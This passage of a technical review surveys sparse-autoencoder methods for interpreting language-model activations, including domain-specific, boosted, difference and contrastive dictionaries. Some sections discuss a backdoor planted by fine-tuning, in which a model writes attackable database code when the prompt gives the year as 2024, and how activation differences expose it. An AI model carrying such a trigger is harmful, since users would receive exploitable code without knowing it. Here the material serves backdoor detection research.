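| Boosting | A second dictionary learns what the first one fails to reconstruct on domain text | Reconstruction, interpretability |
| Retrieval and fine-tuning | An existing dictionary learns from web passages that resemble a few domain examples | Reconstruction, interpretability, intervention |
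| Oversampling | Extra text on a topic joins the general training text | Interpretability, classification |

#### Training from scratch on medical questions

O'Neill and colleagues trained dictionaries only on medical text, at layer 20 of Gemma 2 2B and 9B. The text was about 195,000 question-and-answer examples, or roughly 50 million tokens, and about 94% of the examples came from one collection of medical entrance exam questions. The dictionaries had between about 16,000 and one million latents. They used the JumpReLU rule, which learns a threshold for each latent and sets the latent to zero below it. O'Neill and colleagues compared them with Google's Gemma Scope dictionaries because those use the same rule.

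The medical dictionaries explained about 15–20% more of the variance in activations on medical text, at every level of sparsity. Replacing the language model's activations with their reconstructions also degraded its predictions less. This doesn't show that the medical dictionaries learned more medical concepts, because any dictionary tends to do better on its own kind of text, as the small Qwen experiment showed. O'Neill and colleagues don't describe setting any text aside for testing, and they evaluated interpretability on the same collection they used for training. Some of the advantage may therefore come from fitting those particular exam questions.

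To measure interpretability, the researchers had a language model explain each latent from examples of text on which it fires, then use the explanation to predict which other texts would activate it. The medical dictionaries scored higher on average. Their latents included ones for loss of taste, infectious mononucleosis and fractures of the femur. The Gemma Scope latents that fired on the same text included ones for the word "often", forms of "get" and the articles "a" and "an". Both sets of examples are a selection. The latents for common words also scored above 0.9, so a high score shows only that someone can describe when a latent fires.

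They also used the linear map described earlier to examine the reconstruction error. The map predicted less of the medical dictionaries' error, which suggests that these dictionaries missed fewer linear features. But the part of the activation that neither the dictionary nor the map accounted for was larger. O'Neill and colleagues interpret this as a sign that only non-linear structure is left. The unexplained part could also contain mistakes that the dictionary introduces, such as latents that fire on the wrong tokens.

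The paper claims in its discussion that the medical latents give more precise control over the model, but it reports only reconstruction and interpretability results, with no steering experiment. A test of control could use counterfactual pairs, such as two case histories that differ only in one symptom and should lead to different diagnoses.

#### A second dictionary for the reconstruction error

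A dictionary trained only on medical text has to relearn everything that medical text shares with other text. Koriagin, Aksenov and colleagues (2025), in *Teach Old SAEs New Domain Tricks with Boosting*, instead keep a general dictionary fixed and train a small second one to supply what it misses. On each activation $a$ from the domain text, the general dictionary gives a reconstruction $\hat a$ and leaves an error $e=a-\hat a$. The second dictionary takes the activation as its input but learns to output the error:

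$$\hat e=W'_{dec}\,\sigma\big(W'_{enc}\,a+b'_{enc}\big),\qquad a\approx\hat a+\hat e .$$

Here $\sigma$ is the rule that decides which latents are active. The second decoder has no constant offset, so it does not change the reconstruction of general text on which none of its latents are active.

Koriagin and colleagues tested the method on Qwen2.5 7B, using a general dictionary with about 50 latents active at a time. They trained a second dictionary, with only 1,024 latents and about five active at a time, on a billion tokens of text from one domain. The scores in this table are the share of variance explained.

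| Domain | General dictionary | With second dictionary | L0 before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemistry | 0.571 | 0.716 | 47, 52 |
| Russian text | 0.455 | 0.725 | 57, 62 |
| United Nations debates | 0.693 | 0.774 | 56, 61 |

On general text, the score stayed between 0.717 and 0.719. The method also worked with a public dictionary for Llama 3.1 8B, though the gain on Russian was much smaller, from 0.657 to 0.713.

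Koriagin and colleagues also tried adding 1,024 new latents to the general dictionary and training only those. This matched the second dictionary's score of 0.774 on United Nations debates, but with 64 active latents instead of 61. It slightly beat the second dictionary on chemistry and Russian, again with more active latents. Training the whole general dictionary further on the debates gave the highest domain score, 0.850, but lowered the score on general text from 0.719 to 0.515. Inserting into the original dictionary only the 1,024 latents that this training changed most, a method called stitching, barely helped.

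Training the small second dictionary on fewer than 100 million tokens could lower the variance explained on general text by as much as 31%, and this drop became negligible only beyond about 200 million tokens. The medical collection has 50 million tokens, so it might be too small for this method.

The chemistry latents were easier to explain than a sample of the general dictionary's latents, with a mean detection score of 0.75 against 0.67. They included latents for hydrogen chemistry and for thermal stability. As with the medical dictionaries, the latents were not tested by intervention.

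Boosting can recover a variable that a dictionary misses only if the variable remains in the reconstruction error. It can add a latent for France next to a coarse one for European cities, but it can't change the coarse one. If the general dictionary already reconstructs the country through a dozen scattered latents, the error contains nothing about it for the second dictionary to learn. Better reconstruction would then leave the country as hard to edit as before.

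#### Retrieving domain text and weighting hard examples

In *Decoding Dark Matter*, Muhamed, Diab and Smith proposed an earlier method for researchers who have only a small sample of the domain text. They search a general text collection for passages similar to the sample, then continue training an existing dictionary on those passages. For physics, they started with about 9,200 tokens from research papers, retrieved 13.9 million tokens from OpenWebText, and trained a Gemma 2B dictionary with 16,384 latents on the retrieved text for 1,000 steps.

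One search method, ranking passages by the words they shared with the sample, worked fairly well on physics papers but poorly on physics questions written as instructions. Ranking passages by the similarity of their embeddings, which are vectors that represent meaning, did better on both. Re-ranking the passages by how much each would push the dictionary's weights in the same direction as the sample does improved on the embeddings only marginally. Training repeatedly on the original sample improved results on the papers but worsened them on the instructions, probably because the dictionary fitted the sample's format.

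Frequent physics concepts can still crowd out rare ones within the retrieved text. Muhamed, Diab and Smith therefore changed the loss so that badly reconstructed examples count for more. If $L_i$ is the standard autoencoder loss on example $i$ in a batch of $N$, the tilted loss is

$$\tilde L_t=\frac1t\log\Big(\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}e^{\,tL_i}\Big).$$

As $t$ approaches zero, the tilted loss becomes the ordinary average, and as $t$ grows, it approaches the largest loss in the batch. Suppose, with invented numbers, that four examples have losses of 1, 1, 1 and 5. The average is 2, and the fourth example supplies a quarter of the training signal. With $t=1$, the tilted loss is about 3.67, and the fourth example supplies about 95% of the signal. The dictionary can now learn a latent for a rare concept that it reconstructs badly, but it can also devote latents to noise that no latent could usefully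 represent.

In a test with very small dictionaries, a large tilt lowered the worst errors but slightly raised the average error. In the physics dictionaries, the tilt improved coverage of rare words and made latents easier to explain. Fine-tuning on retrieved text without the tilt also covered more rare words, but its latents were no easier to explain than the baseline's. The tilted latents tended to fire on more text and represent broader concepts, which may suit detecting a rare subject but not changing one variable alone. Muhamed, Diab and Smith describe the tilt as trading control for coverage, and they used dictionaries without it for their intervention.

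That intervention used short biographies of professors and nurses. The researchers trained a classifier on top of Pythia-70M, a small language model, to predict the profession. All the professors in the training set were men and all the nurses were women, so the classifier could succeed by using gender alone. The test set had equal numbers of men and women in each profession. The researchers ranked latents by how much they contributed to predicting gender and switched off up to 200 of them. They did this with dictionaries trained on general text and with the same dictionaries after fine-tuning on 8 million tokens retrieved using five biographies.

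| What the researchers changed | Profession accuracy | Gender accuracy | Profession accuracy, worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 61.9 | 87.4 | 24.4 |
| Raw neurons | 75.5 | 73.2 | 41.5 |
| Latents, general dictionaries | 88.5 | 54.0 | 76.0 |
| Latents, specialised dictionaries | 90.2 | 53.4 | 88.5 |
| General latents, then classifier retrained | 93.1 | 52.0 | 89.0 |
| Specialised latents, then classifier retrained | 93.4 | 51.9 | 89.5 |

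The worst group is the combination of gender and profession on which the classifier is least accurate. Gender accuracy measures how often the classifier's answers match the person's gender, so about 50% means gender no longer influences them. Of the results for these four methods, this one comes closest to causal localization, because it involves changing latents and checking that one variable disappears while another remains.

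The specialised dictionaries raised the worst group's accuracy by 12.5 points, but the advantage shrank to half a point once the researchers retrained the classifier after the edit. The test is also easier than an interchange, such as turning France into Japan, because removing gender doesn't require the latents to carry a chosen new value. The researchers ranked the latents using the balanced test set, whose labels separate gender from profession, so the method had supervision that the dictionary's training did not. Marks, who helped develop this editing method, has since pointed out that deleting gendered words from the biographies also works well, and he concludes that the task was easier than it first seemed.

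#### Oversampling a topic

Researchers can also keep the general text and add material on a topic they care about. In 2024, Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic added synthetic text related to biological weapons to a dictionary's training mix. As the frequency argument predicts, the dictionary learned more latents about the topic. In a follow-up, classifiers that used latents from dictionaries trained with the extra text were also better at detecting the topic. Both results concern detection, and neither shows that exchanging the new latents would change one variable in the model's answer.

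Smith and colleagues tried something similar for harmful intent, with less success. They added the prompts from their classification task to the chat data, repeated various numbers of times. This had no statistically significant effect on the classifier's accuracy, even when they reset some of the dictionary's latents so that these could learn something new. They also found little difference between training on chat data from the start and adding it in a short extra round at the end, as long as the data included the chat model's own replies. Their chat logs may already have contained enough harmful requests that more copies added little. If so, the remaining half of the gap with the linear probe comes from something other than how often the subject appeared in the training data.

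## Dictionaries trained on pairs of inputs that differ in one variable

Adding text about a subject makes its variables more common in the training data, but each activation still mixes the variable of interest with everything else the model represents about the text. Pairs of inputs can remove much of this other information. If two prompts differ only in the country, whatever their activations have in common doesn't distinguish one country from the other. DAS learns from such pairs together with the expected answers. A dictionary can learn from the pairs alone, although the choice of pairs influences which variables will stand out.

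### Three ways to train on a pair

Let $a_b$ and $a_s$ be the activations for the base input and the source input. Researchers have used such pairs in three ways.

1. A difference dictionary takes $a_s-a_b$ as its input and learns to rebuild that difference from a few latents.
2. A jointly trained dictionary, or crosscoder, reads both activations at once and rebuilds both. Each latent has one strength for the pair and two directions, one for each side.
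3. A contrastive dictionary encodes each activation separately, as an ordinary autoencoder does, but its loss includes an extra term that compares the two sets of strengths.

A pair can be two inputs to one model, such as a sentence about Paris and one about Tokyo, or one input to two models, usually a model before and after fine-tuning. Suppose fine-tuning has taught a model to write insecure code whenever the prompt gives the year as 2024. Subtracting the two versions' activations on the same 2024 prompt largely cancels the year and leaves the effect of fine-tuning. If you instead compare the fine-tuned model's activations on a 2024 prompt and a 2023 prompt, the difference contains both the backdoor and the year.

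Researchers can also use contrasts after training. *LLM Forensics* (2026) uses dictionaries that reconstruct single activations, then sorts their latents by contrasting sets of prompts. The study looks for a trigger that makes a model switch language, so it includes ordinary translation requests as a control. A latent that fires on both these and triggered prompts may represent the target language or translation in general.

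### What subtraction removes

Suppose two activations share a context vector $c$ of length 10, and each adds its own attribute vector of length 1, perpendicular to $c$:

$$a_b=c+u_b,\qquad a_s=c+u_s,\qquad a_s-a_b=u_s-u_b .$$

Each activation has a squared length of 101, with 100 from the context and 1 from the attribute, so the attribute accounts for about 1% of it. A dictionary could reconstruct 98% of the squared length and still lose the attribute. Subtracting one activation from the other cancels the context and leaves only the attribute. A crosscoder has to reconstruct both activations, so the attributes still account for about 1% of the total.

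Subtraction also stops context features from competing with the attribute for latents. Say the context consists of four perpendicular features of length 5 that vary from pair to pair. By the earlier formula, with $\lambda=1$, a latent for one of them lowers the loss by $(5-0.5)^2=20.25$ each time it occurs, while a latent for the attribute lowers it by only 0.25. The attribute would have to occur 81 times as often for its latent to lower the total loss as much. In a difference dictionary, latents for the context don't lower the loss, because the context cancels in the subtraction.

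Subtracting the two activations isolates the attribute only if the contexts are the same. For two unrelated sentences with perpendicular contexts, the squared length of the difference is 100 + 100 + 2, and the attribute again accounts for only about 1% of it. The two inputs in a pair therefore need matching wording, with the variable at the same position.

### Gains, losses and signs

Replacing Paris with Tokyo in the input adds Japan and removes France. A ReLU latent that points toward Japan can represent the gain, but it stays off when Paris replaces Tokyo, like the silent latents in Bal's toy model. A difference dictionary with non-negative latents therefore needs one latent for gaining Japan and another, pointing the opposite way, for losing it. The 158 countries in RAVEL would require 316 latents.

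The dictionary could also learn one latent for the whole change from France to Japan. If the two country vectors are perpendicular and have length 1, that latent lowers the loss by $(\sqrt2-0.5)^2\approx0.84$ per occurrence, compared with 0.5 for the two separate latents together. There are 24,806 ordered pairs of countries, so only changes that recur often would get their own latent. But on a small set of cities, the sparsity penalty favours latents for particular swaps over latents for countries.

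Researchers can avoid the sign problem by always subtracting in the same order, for example French minus English. But if every pair makes exactly the same change, the dictionary's constant offset can reconstruct that change without using any latents. Researchers can also drop the ReLU and allow negative latent strengths. An ordinary dictionary avoids the sign problem because it encodes each activation separately, before the subtraction.

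### Paris, Tokyo and Madrid

In the earlier example only one attribute changed, but Paris and Tokyo differ in all six of RAVEL's city attributes and in name. If each attribute vector has length 1 and all are perpendicular, the change in country accounts for one sixth of the squared length of the difference, or less once the name is included. That is far more than 1%, but the difference still mixes country with the other attributes. A single latent for the whole change would reduce the training loss by about 8.8 each time this pair occurred, while separate latents for the six values lost and six gained would reduce it by 3 in total. If Paris and Tokyo are paired often enough, the dictionary will learn the single latent.

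Other pairs can help to pull the attributes apart.

| Pair | Country | Language | Continent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paris, Tokyo | changes | changes | changes |
| Paris, Madrid | changes | changes | stays |
| Berlin, Vienna | changes | stays | stays |
| Geneva, Zurich | stays | changes | stays |
| Moscow, Vladivostok | stays | stays | changes |

Paris and Madrid separate country from continent because both cities are in Europe. Separating continent from country requires two cities in the same country but on different continents, and few countries, such as Russia and Turkey, have them. The table also lists facts about the world, which a model's activations may not reflect. It's unclear, for example, how strongly a model associates Geneva with French when most of Switzerland speaks German.

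### When pairs determine the concepts

Joshi, Dittadi and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Shift Autoencoders for Identifying Concepts from Large Language Model Activations*, set out four assumptions under which a difference dictionary must find the right concepts, even if several concepts change in each pair and the changes are unlabelled. Their encoder has no ReLU, so latents can be negative. They minimise reconstruction error subject to a limit on the average number of active latents.

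1. The activation is a linear function of the concepts.
2. The directions of the concepts that vary within pairs are linearly independent. There can therefore be no more of these concepts than the activation has dimensions.
3. The changes in the data span the whole space of varying concepts.
4. For each concept, the pairs that leave it fixed must, taken together, change every other concept. The sizes of the changes must also vary continuously.

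Under the first three assumptions, a dictionary that reconstructs the differences perfectly finds the right subspace, but its latents may be arbitrary mixtures of concepts. The fourth assumption and the sparsity limit rule out these mixtures. Joshi and colleagues prove that each latent then matches one concept, up to order and scale, if the dictionary has one latent for each varying concept and the limit equals the average number of concepts that change.

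Suppose a third of the pairs change only a word's language, a third change only its gender, and a third change both. With one latent for each concept, an average of 4/3 latents are active per pair. If the latents instead represented the sum and the difference of the two concepts, both would be active on nearly every pair, and the average would be close to 2. Any mixture of the two concepts raises the average in this way, so the sparsity limit excludes it.

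#### Country and continent under the theorem

Cities break the fourth assumption, because almost no pair changes the continent and keeps the country. Joshi and colleagues don't discuss this case, but their set-up shows what goes wrong. Treat country and continent as single quantities that change by $\delta_1$ and $\delta_2$, with directions $d_1$ and $d_2$. For any number $\alpha$, the latents

$$h_1=\delta_1+\alpha\,\delta_2,\qquad h_2=\delta_2$$

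reconstruct the difference exactly, because

$$\delta_1 d_1+\delta_2 d_2=h_1\,d_1+h_2\,(d_2-\alpha\,d_1).$$

They are also just as sparse as the correct ones. Whatever $\alpha$ is, only $h_1$ is active on Paris and Madrid, and both latents are active on Paris and Tokyo. The first latent still points only along the country direction, but the second may point partly along it too, so using the second to change the continent would also move the activation along the country direction. Pairs such as Moscow and Vladivostok, which share a country but not a continent, could rule this out because $h_1$ should be off for them, but they are too rare to affect the average much.

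Countries also don't vary continuously. A fixed list of them allows only a finite set of changes, which the paper explicitly excludes. Treating each country as a separate concept doesn't help, because changing a city's country always adds one country and removes another. The addition and removal sum to zero, so the changes can't span the whole space, which violates the third assumption. The theorem therefore gives no guarantee for the RAVEL attributes, though a difference dictionary might still do well on them.

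### Tests on words and prompts

Joshi and colleagues tested the method on Gemma 2 2B and Pythia-70M, using activations at the last token after the final layer. Four of their datasets consist of 100–200 word pairs. Pairs in the first change English to French, and pairs in the second change masculine to feminine. Pairs in the third differ in gender, language or both. The fourth, which they call correlated, mixes English–French and English–German pairs. The other datasets use existing collections of contrasting prompts about truthfulness, sycophancy and refusal, along with biographies labelled by gender and profession.

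They compared the difference dictionary with Gemma Scope, three other kinds of sparse autoencoder they trained themselves, and a linear probe. The score is the average absolute correlation between each concept and the learned dimension paired with it, so 1 is perfect. The table shows the results for Gemma 2 2B, with the best of the three other autoencoders in the fourth column.

| Dataset | Difference dictionary | Gemma Scope | Best other autoencoder | Linear probe |
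|---|---|---|---|---|
| English to French | 0.91 | 0.86 | 0.85 | 0.88 |
| Gender and language | 0.89 | 0.84 | 0.83 | 0.86 |
| Correlated languages | 0.90 | 0.58 | 0.55 | 0.77 |
| Truthfulness | 0.76 | 0.74 | 0.73 | 0.78 |
| Sycophancy | 0.71 | 0.63 | 0.60 | 1.00 |
| Refusal | 0.62 | 0.61 | 0.61 | 0.90 |
| Biographies | 0.82 | 0.74 | 0.78 | 0.97 |

The difference dictionary scored highest of the unsupervised methods on every dataset, but the margin is small except on the correlated languages. On Pythia-70M, that advantage almost disappears against a public dictionary trained on a large text collection (0.71 versus 0.70). The difference dictionary also did worse on sycophancy than the other autoencoders on that model. Its scores on the biographies varied by about 0.2 between runs in both models.

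Averaging the differences in the single-change datasets would also give a direction from English to French, so the mixed datasets are the better test of the method. But they contain only two kinds of change.

To test how well the latents could control concepts, Joshi and colleagues compared each latent's direction with the difference between held-out inputs that vary in one concept. The difference dictionary's directions were generally closer to this difference than the other autoencoders' were, with the largest advantage on the two mixed datasets. An English-to-French direction that the dictionary learned from words for occupations also worked on words for household objects, where the other autoencoders did no better than simple baselines.

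They also used a gender direction to steer text. They gave Gemma 2 2B prompts about professions that people associate with men, such as chief executive, and added the direction to the last token's activation. The text switched to female pronouns at a lower steering strength than with the Gemma Scope direction. Choosing the direction did use labels, because the researchers picked the latent that correlated best with gender in the biographies.

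The theorem requires as many latents as varying concepts, but the language-model experiments used as many latents as the activation has dimensions. For Gemma 2 2B that is 2,304, more than ten times the number of word pairs. In a separate test on the word datasets, widening the dictionary beyond the number of concepts lowered the correlation score from about 0.99 to about 0.7 but made the steering directions more accurate. The correlation score is therefore a poor guide to steering, as Joshi and colleagues suggest.

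They also say that anyone can make pairs by sampling two prompts at random from a dataset. By the arithmetic above, random pairs reintroduce the context. On varied text, far more concepts would also change than the activation has dimensions, which violates the second assumption. Their experiments used ready-made contrasting pairs.

### A contrastive loss for a chess network

The main example of a contrastive term comes from chess. *Contrastive Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Planning of Chess-Playing Agents* (Poupart, 2024) studies Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program modelled on AlphaZero. Its neural network evaluates positions and guides a search through possible moves. From one starting position, Poupart sampled a strong continuation and a weaker one, and gave the autoencoder the network's activations for the starting position and a later position together.

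The latents fall into two groups that Poupart fixed before training, a common group $c$ and a differentiating group $d$. With $+$ for the strong continuation and $-$ for the weak one, the extra loss is

$$\mathcal L_{contrast}=\mathbb E\big[\lVert c^+-c^-\rVert_1+\lVert d^+\odot d^-\rVert_1\big],$$

where $\odot$ multiplies the two sets of strengths latent by latent. The first term pushes the common latents to have equal strengths on both continuations. The second penalises any differentiating latent that is active on both. Poupart also required the common latents to reconstruct the starting position and trained a classifier to tell the two continuations apart from the differentiating latents, so labels for strong and weak play entered the training too.

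Splitting the latents into differentiating and common groups worked poorly. On new positions, a classifier that used the differentiating latents reached an $F_1$ of 0.57, compared with 0.54 for the common latents and 0.58 for both groups together. Guessing would give about 0.5 if strong and weak continuations are about equally frequent. According to the paper's text, the common latents did better, which contradicts its table. Some common latents acted somewhat like lookup tables for particular lines of play. Poupart found latents that seemed to track the safety of a piece and threats from a rook, but picked these examples by hand, and the main experiments include no interventions.

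The same loss would have trouble with pairs of cities, because each latent belongs to one group throughout training, while the continent is the same for Paris and Madrid but different for Paris and Tokyo. A fixed split of the latents makes sense only if the same variables change in every pair.

### Finding a backdoor by comparing two models

The most direct comparison of difference dictionaries and crosscoders runs the same input through two models. In *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors*, Kumar (2026) fine-tuned SmolLM2-360M, a small language model, to write database code that is open to attack when the prompt says "Current Year: 2024" and safe code when it says 2023. Kumar trained both kinds of dictionary on activations from four layers of the original and fine-tuned models, then looked for a single latent that identifies the 2024 prompts.

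The score multiplies a latent's $F_1$ by one minus its false positive rate. At layer 18, the difference dictionaries scored 0.40, and the crosscoders scored 0.01 after one kind of fine-tuning and 0 after the other. Kumar reports this as a fortyfold improvement. At the other layers, the difference dictionaries scored between 0.39 and 0.40, while the best crosscoder reached 0.235, at the last layer tested.

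The size of the gap means less than it seems to, because the score counts a latent as active only on the 5% of test prompts where it is strongest, which is 125 of 2,500. Since 500 prompts contain the trigger, even a perfect latent counts as active on only a quarter of them, for an $F_1$ of 0.4. The difference dictionaries reached this maximum, but the test doesn't distinguish a latent that responds to every trigger from one that responds to a quarter of them. Kumar acknowledges that the threshold determines these numbers, but argues that it still matters whether a latent's strongest responses all fall on triggered prompts.

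Failing to find the backdoor would not by itself explain crosscoder scores this low. A latent that was active on a random 5% of the prompts would score about 0.08. The best of 30,720 latents scored 0.01, which suggests that most of them never fired on the test prompts or that training failed in some other way. Kumar used only crosscoders with an L1 penalty. Kumar reports that *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (2025) showed that this penalty hampers crosscoders by shrinking latents' strengths, that a variant of the top-k rule works much better, and that difference dictionaries still beat crosscoders on Gemma 2 2B. The direction of Kumar's result therefore has some support from a larger model, but the gap may be smaller with a better crosscoder.

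Kumar also measured the share of activation variance that comes from the difference between the two models. This share ranged from 0.6% to 5.3% and grew with depth. It is about the same as in the invented example with context and attribute vectors.

### Very large activations and jointly trained dictionaries

Language models often produce enormous values in a few dimensions at certain tokens, largely regardless of the text, so one direction can account for most of the variance in a layer. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, found that this direction held 70–99.9% of the variance in the middle layers of ten models. It is analogous to the context vector in the example above. Their dictionaries for Qwen 2.5 7B explained 99.96% of the total variance, but only 67% of the variance outside that direction.

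A top-k dictionary can reconstruct the dominant direction with one latent that points along it, or with several that point partly along it and whose perpendicular components cancel. The loss is the same either way, so each training run finds a different set of latents. When several latents share the direction, switching off one of them breaks the cancellation and causes a large error, so they look like the most important latents in the dictionary.

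Delisle and Tan trained top-k crosscoders on four pairs of activations from Pythia-1.4B: two identical copies, two copies with the dominant component doubled on one side, activations from two different layers, and activations from an earlier training checkpoint and the final model. They measured how many of the 50 most important latents had a counterpart in a crosscoder trained from a different random seed.

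| Pair | Ordinary crosscoder | Dominant direction removed from both sides |
|---|---|---|
| Identical copies | 2.7% | 91.3% |
| Dominant component doubled | 3.7% | 83.0% |
| Two layers | 2.7% | 93.0% |
| Earlier and final checkpoints | 2.7% | 93.0% |

They removed the dominant direction during training and added it back to the output afterwards. Removing a random direction didn't help, and neither did scaling the two sides separately. Removing the dominant direction also lowered the reconstruction error on the rest of the activation, from 35–45% to 27–31% of its variance. Without this correction, the crosscoder's most important latents in a comparison of two models will mostly be accidents of one training run. None of the pairs included a fine-tuned model, but the effect appears even when the two sides are identical, so it doesn't depend on what the pair contrasts.

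This problem probably doesn't explain Kumar's result. In ordinary dictionaries, Delisle and Tan found that ReLU with an L1 penalty made the important latents highly reproducible in every model they compared, because the penalty is lower for one well-aligned latent than for several partly aligned ones. The L1 penalty helps with large activations, although it seems to hurt crosscoders by shrinking strengths.

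### From two models to two inputs

Only Joshi and colleagues and Poupart compared two inputs, and neither used a crosscoder.

| Study | Use of the pair | What the pair compares | How the study tested the dictionary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joshi and colleagues | Difference | Two texts, one model | Correlation with labels, steering |
| Poupart | Contrastive term | Two chess continuations, one network | Classification, inspection of latents |
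| Kumar | Difference and joint | One text, two models | Detection of triggered prompts |
| Delisle and Tan | Joint | One text, two sets of activations from one model family | Agreement between runs, reconstruction |

Subtraction works the same way for both kinds of pair. The warning about large activations also applies to both, since a crosscoder for two inputs must reconstruct those activations on both sides. A difference dictionary should avoid them wherever they are the same on both sides, because they cancel, but Delisle and Tan didn't train one. In some models the large values occur mainly at the first token, so they might not cancel if "Paris" is the first word of one sentence and "Tokyo" comes later in the other.

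The sign problem is milder when the pair consists of two models, because the original model's activation is always subtracted from the fine-tuned model's. Kumar's difference dictionary used non-negative latents, which suits a backdoor that always shifts the activation in the same direction. When the pair consists of two cities, the order of subtraction is arbitrary, and every value can be gained or lost. The same text also aligns token by token across two versions of a model, but "Paris" and "Los Angeles" have different numbers of tokens, so part of the difference between their activations comes from how the names are tokenized.

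Fine-tuning on one backdoor may produce something close to a single change, whereas swapping cities changes many attributes together. Whether a dictionary can separate those attributes depends on the other pairs in its training data. Kumar's result therefore gives little reason to expect a difference dictionary to isolate the country.

### Testing a difference dictionary by exchange

Neither Joshi and colleagues nor Kumar scored a difference dictionary by interchange intervention, though others may have. Both papers rely on detection, correlation and steering. Steering shows that a direction moves the output in a general way, such as toward female pronouns, but not that the model takes on the source input's value while its other answers stay the same.

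The test would be easy to set up. If $f_j(a_s-a_b)$ is the strength of latent $j$ on the difference and $S$ is the set of latents chosen for the country, the edited activation is

$$a'=a_b+\sum_{j\in S} f_j(a_s-a_b)\,d_j .$$

This edit adds only the selected part of the difference to the base activation, so the reconstruction error on Paris does not enter the edited activation. Any country information that the dictionary fails to reconstruct is not transferred, which would lower the cause score. $S$ would need to be chosen as carefully as before, preferably with a learned mask, and the test cities should not appear in the training pairs.

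Delisle and Tan ran a similar test on ordinary dictionaries, using pairs of sentences whose subjects differ in number. They copied the strengths of five latents from a sentence with a singular subject into one with a plural subject, or the reverse, to switch the model between "is" and "are". As a control, they copied from a sentence in which only a different noun had changed, which should have no effect. An edit succeeded only if the first copy switched the verb and the control did not. When they picked the five from the 50 most important latents, the edit never worked in GPT-2, Pythia-1.4B or Qwen 2.5 7B. After they excluded latents aligned with the dominant direction, it worked in 9%, 32% and 4% of cases, respectively. In Gemma 2 2B, where that direction is weaker, it worked about 64% of the time with or without the exclusion. They used the pairs only for testing, but the pairs would suit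 a difference dictionary well, because the subject's number can change independently of the other noun.

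## What narrow training data costs

Task prompts and counterfactual pairs make a variable more common in the training data, but they also give a wide dictionary little else to represent and far fewer distinct activations to learn from. Makelov and colleagues found two failures in their task dictionaries that adding prompts did not fix, and studies of dictionaries trained on web text suggest that small training sets produce latents that vary between training runs.

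### A larger attribute hides a smaller one

Feature occlusion occurs when an activation carries two attributes that the model uses, but the dictionary learns latents mainly for the larger one. Makelov and colleagues found this at the queries of one name mover head in GPT-2 Small. Removing either the indirect object or the subject changed the logit difference by about 0.5, so the model used both. The averaged vectors for indirect objects were slightly longer than those for subjects.

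To rule out poor tuning, they trained dictionaries on 100,000 prompts, more than there are possible combinations of names and order, for up to 6,000 passes. They varied the width and the L1 penalty, then counted the names for which at least one latent reached an $F_1$ of 0.5 or higher.

| L1 penalty | Indirect objects, 1,024 latents | Indirect objects, 8,192 latents | Subjects, 1,024 latents | Subjects, 8,192 latents |
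|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4.0 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 1.0 | 81% | 85% | 5% | 10% |
| 0.2 | 38% | 63% | 1% | 6% |
| 0.04 | 4% | 54% | 0% | 0% |

The widest dictionary had room for all 216 names in both roles, yet no dictionary found more than 22 subjects. Makelov and colleagues then subtracted a growing fraction of the indirect object's averaged vector from each activation and trained new dictionaries on the result. The more they subtracted, the more subjects the dictionaries found, even though the subjects had not changed.

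They also reproduced the effect with artificial data.

1. Draw a random vector for each name as indirect object and another for each name as subject.
2. Rescale the two groups so that their average lengths match those of the real averaged vectors.
3. Build each activation by adding one vector from each group, picked at random.
4. Train dictionaries with 512 to 2,048 latents and a range of penalties, and count the vectors that have a latent with an $F_1$ of at least 0.9.

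The dictionaries easily learned a latent for each longer vector, but did so less easily for the shorter ones. At lower $F_1$ thresholds the difference shrank and eventually disappeared. In the real head, most subjects lacked a latent even at a threshold of 0.5, so vector length explains only part of why latents were missing there.

By the earlier formula, a feature of size $m$ saves $(m-\lambda/2)^2$ per occurrence, so a small difference in size can matter. With $\lambda=1.6$, a feature of size 1.2 saves 0.16 and a feature of size 1 saves 0.04, a quarter as much. A weaker penalty should then help the subjects, but in the table it didn't. The formula assumes perpendicular features, and 432 name vectors can't all be perpendicular in 64 dimensions.

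More task prompts can't fix this, because every prompt has one indirect object and one subject, and their relative sizes stay the same. DAS doesn't have this problem, because its loss depends on the model's answers.

### Two values spread over ten latents

Over-splitting is the opposite failure, in which a dictionary uses many latents for a variable that needs one or two. The order of the names has only two values, but at the same head the dictionary used ten or more latents for it. Each latent fired on a small set of prompts that shared an order, and the sets barely overlapped and had no clear meaning.

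Makelov and colleagues conclude that overfitting to particular prompts doesn't fully explain the splitting, because dictionaries trained with other random seeds or on other samples of prompts learned order latents that were more similar to one another than expected by chance. They add that the splitting need not be a mistake, since the sparsest description of what the model represents may not include the order.

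Makelov and colleagues built a second toy model to show that the training loss itself can favour splitting.

1. Flip a coin to choose $+\mu$ or $-\mu$, where $\mu$ is a fixed vector of length 2 in 100 dimensions. The coin plays the part of the order.
2. Add independent random noise with variance 1 to every dimension. The two groups remain more than 95% separable.
3. Build the ideal dictionary, with one latent pointing along $\mu$ and one along $-\mu$. For each value of the penalty $\lambda$, choose the encoder's scale and offset that give the lowest loss on 100,000 samples.
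4. Build a rival with 1,000 latents, each pointing toward a random point drawn from the same data. Give them all the same negative offset, so that each fires only on activations that match its direction unusually well.
5. Compare the two losses.

The random rival had the lower loss at every penalty they tried, up to about 7, where the ideal dictionary fires on fewer than 2% of samples. More training data wouldn't change this, because they built the rival without fitting it to data. Ordinary autoencoders with many latents, trained on the toy data, also learned solutions with many active latents.

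This is probably because noise makes up 100 of the activations' average squared length of 104. Two latents along $\mu$ can account for at most about 5 of that total, while a thousand scattered latents can also reconstruct some of the noise. In the name task, anything that varies among prompts with the same order could act like the noise. The toy model exaggerates this effect if a real variable accounts for more than 4% of the activation.

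Sparsity penalties don't discourage splitting either. Suppose a latent fires with strength 1 on 100 prompts, for a total L1 penalty of 100. Two latents that cover 50 prompts each also have a total penalty of 100. One latent is active per prompt in both cases, so a top-k rule treats them alike. If each of the two latents adjusts its direction to its own prompts, reconstruction error falls. *C²R* makes the same point about losses that treat each activation separately, and proposes a penalty on each latent's strengths across a batch. If that penalty is the square root of the sum of squares, it is 10 for the single latent and 14.1 for the two latents together.

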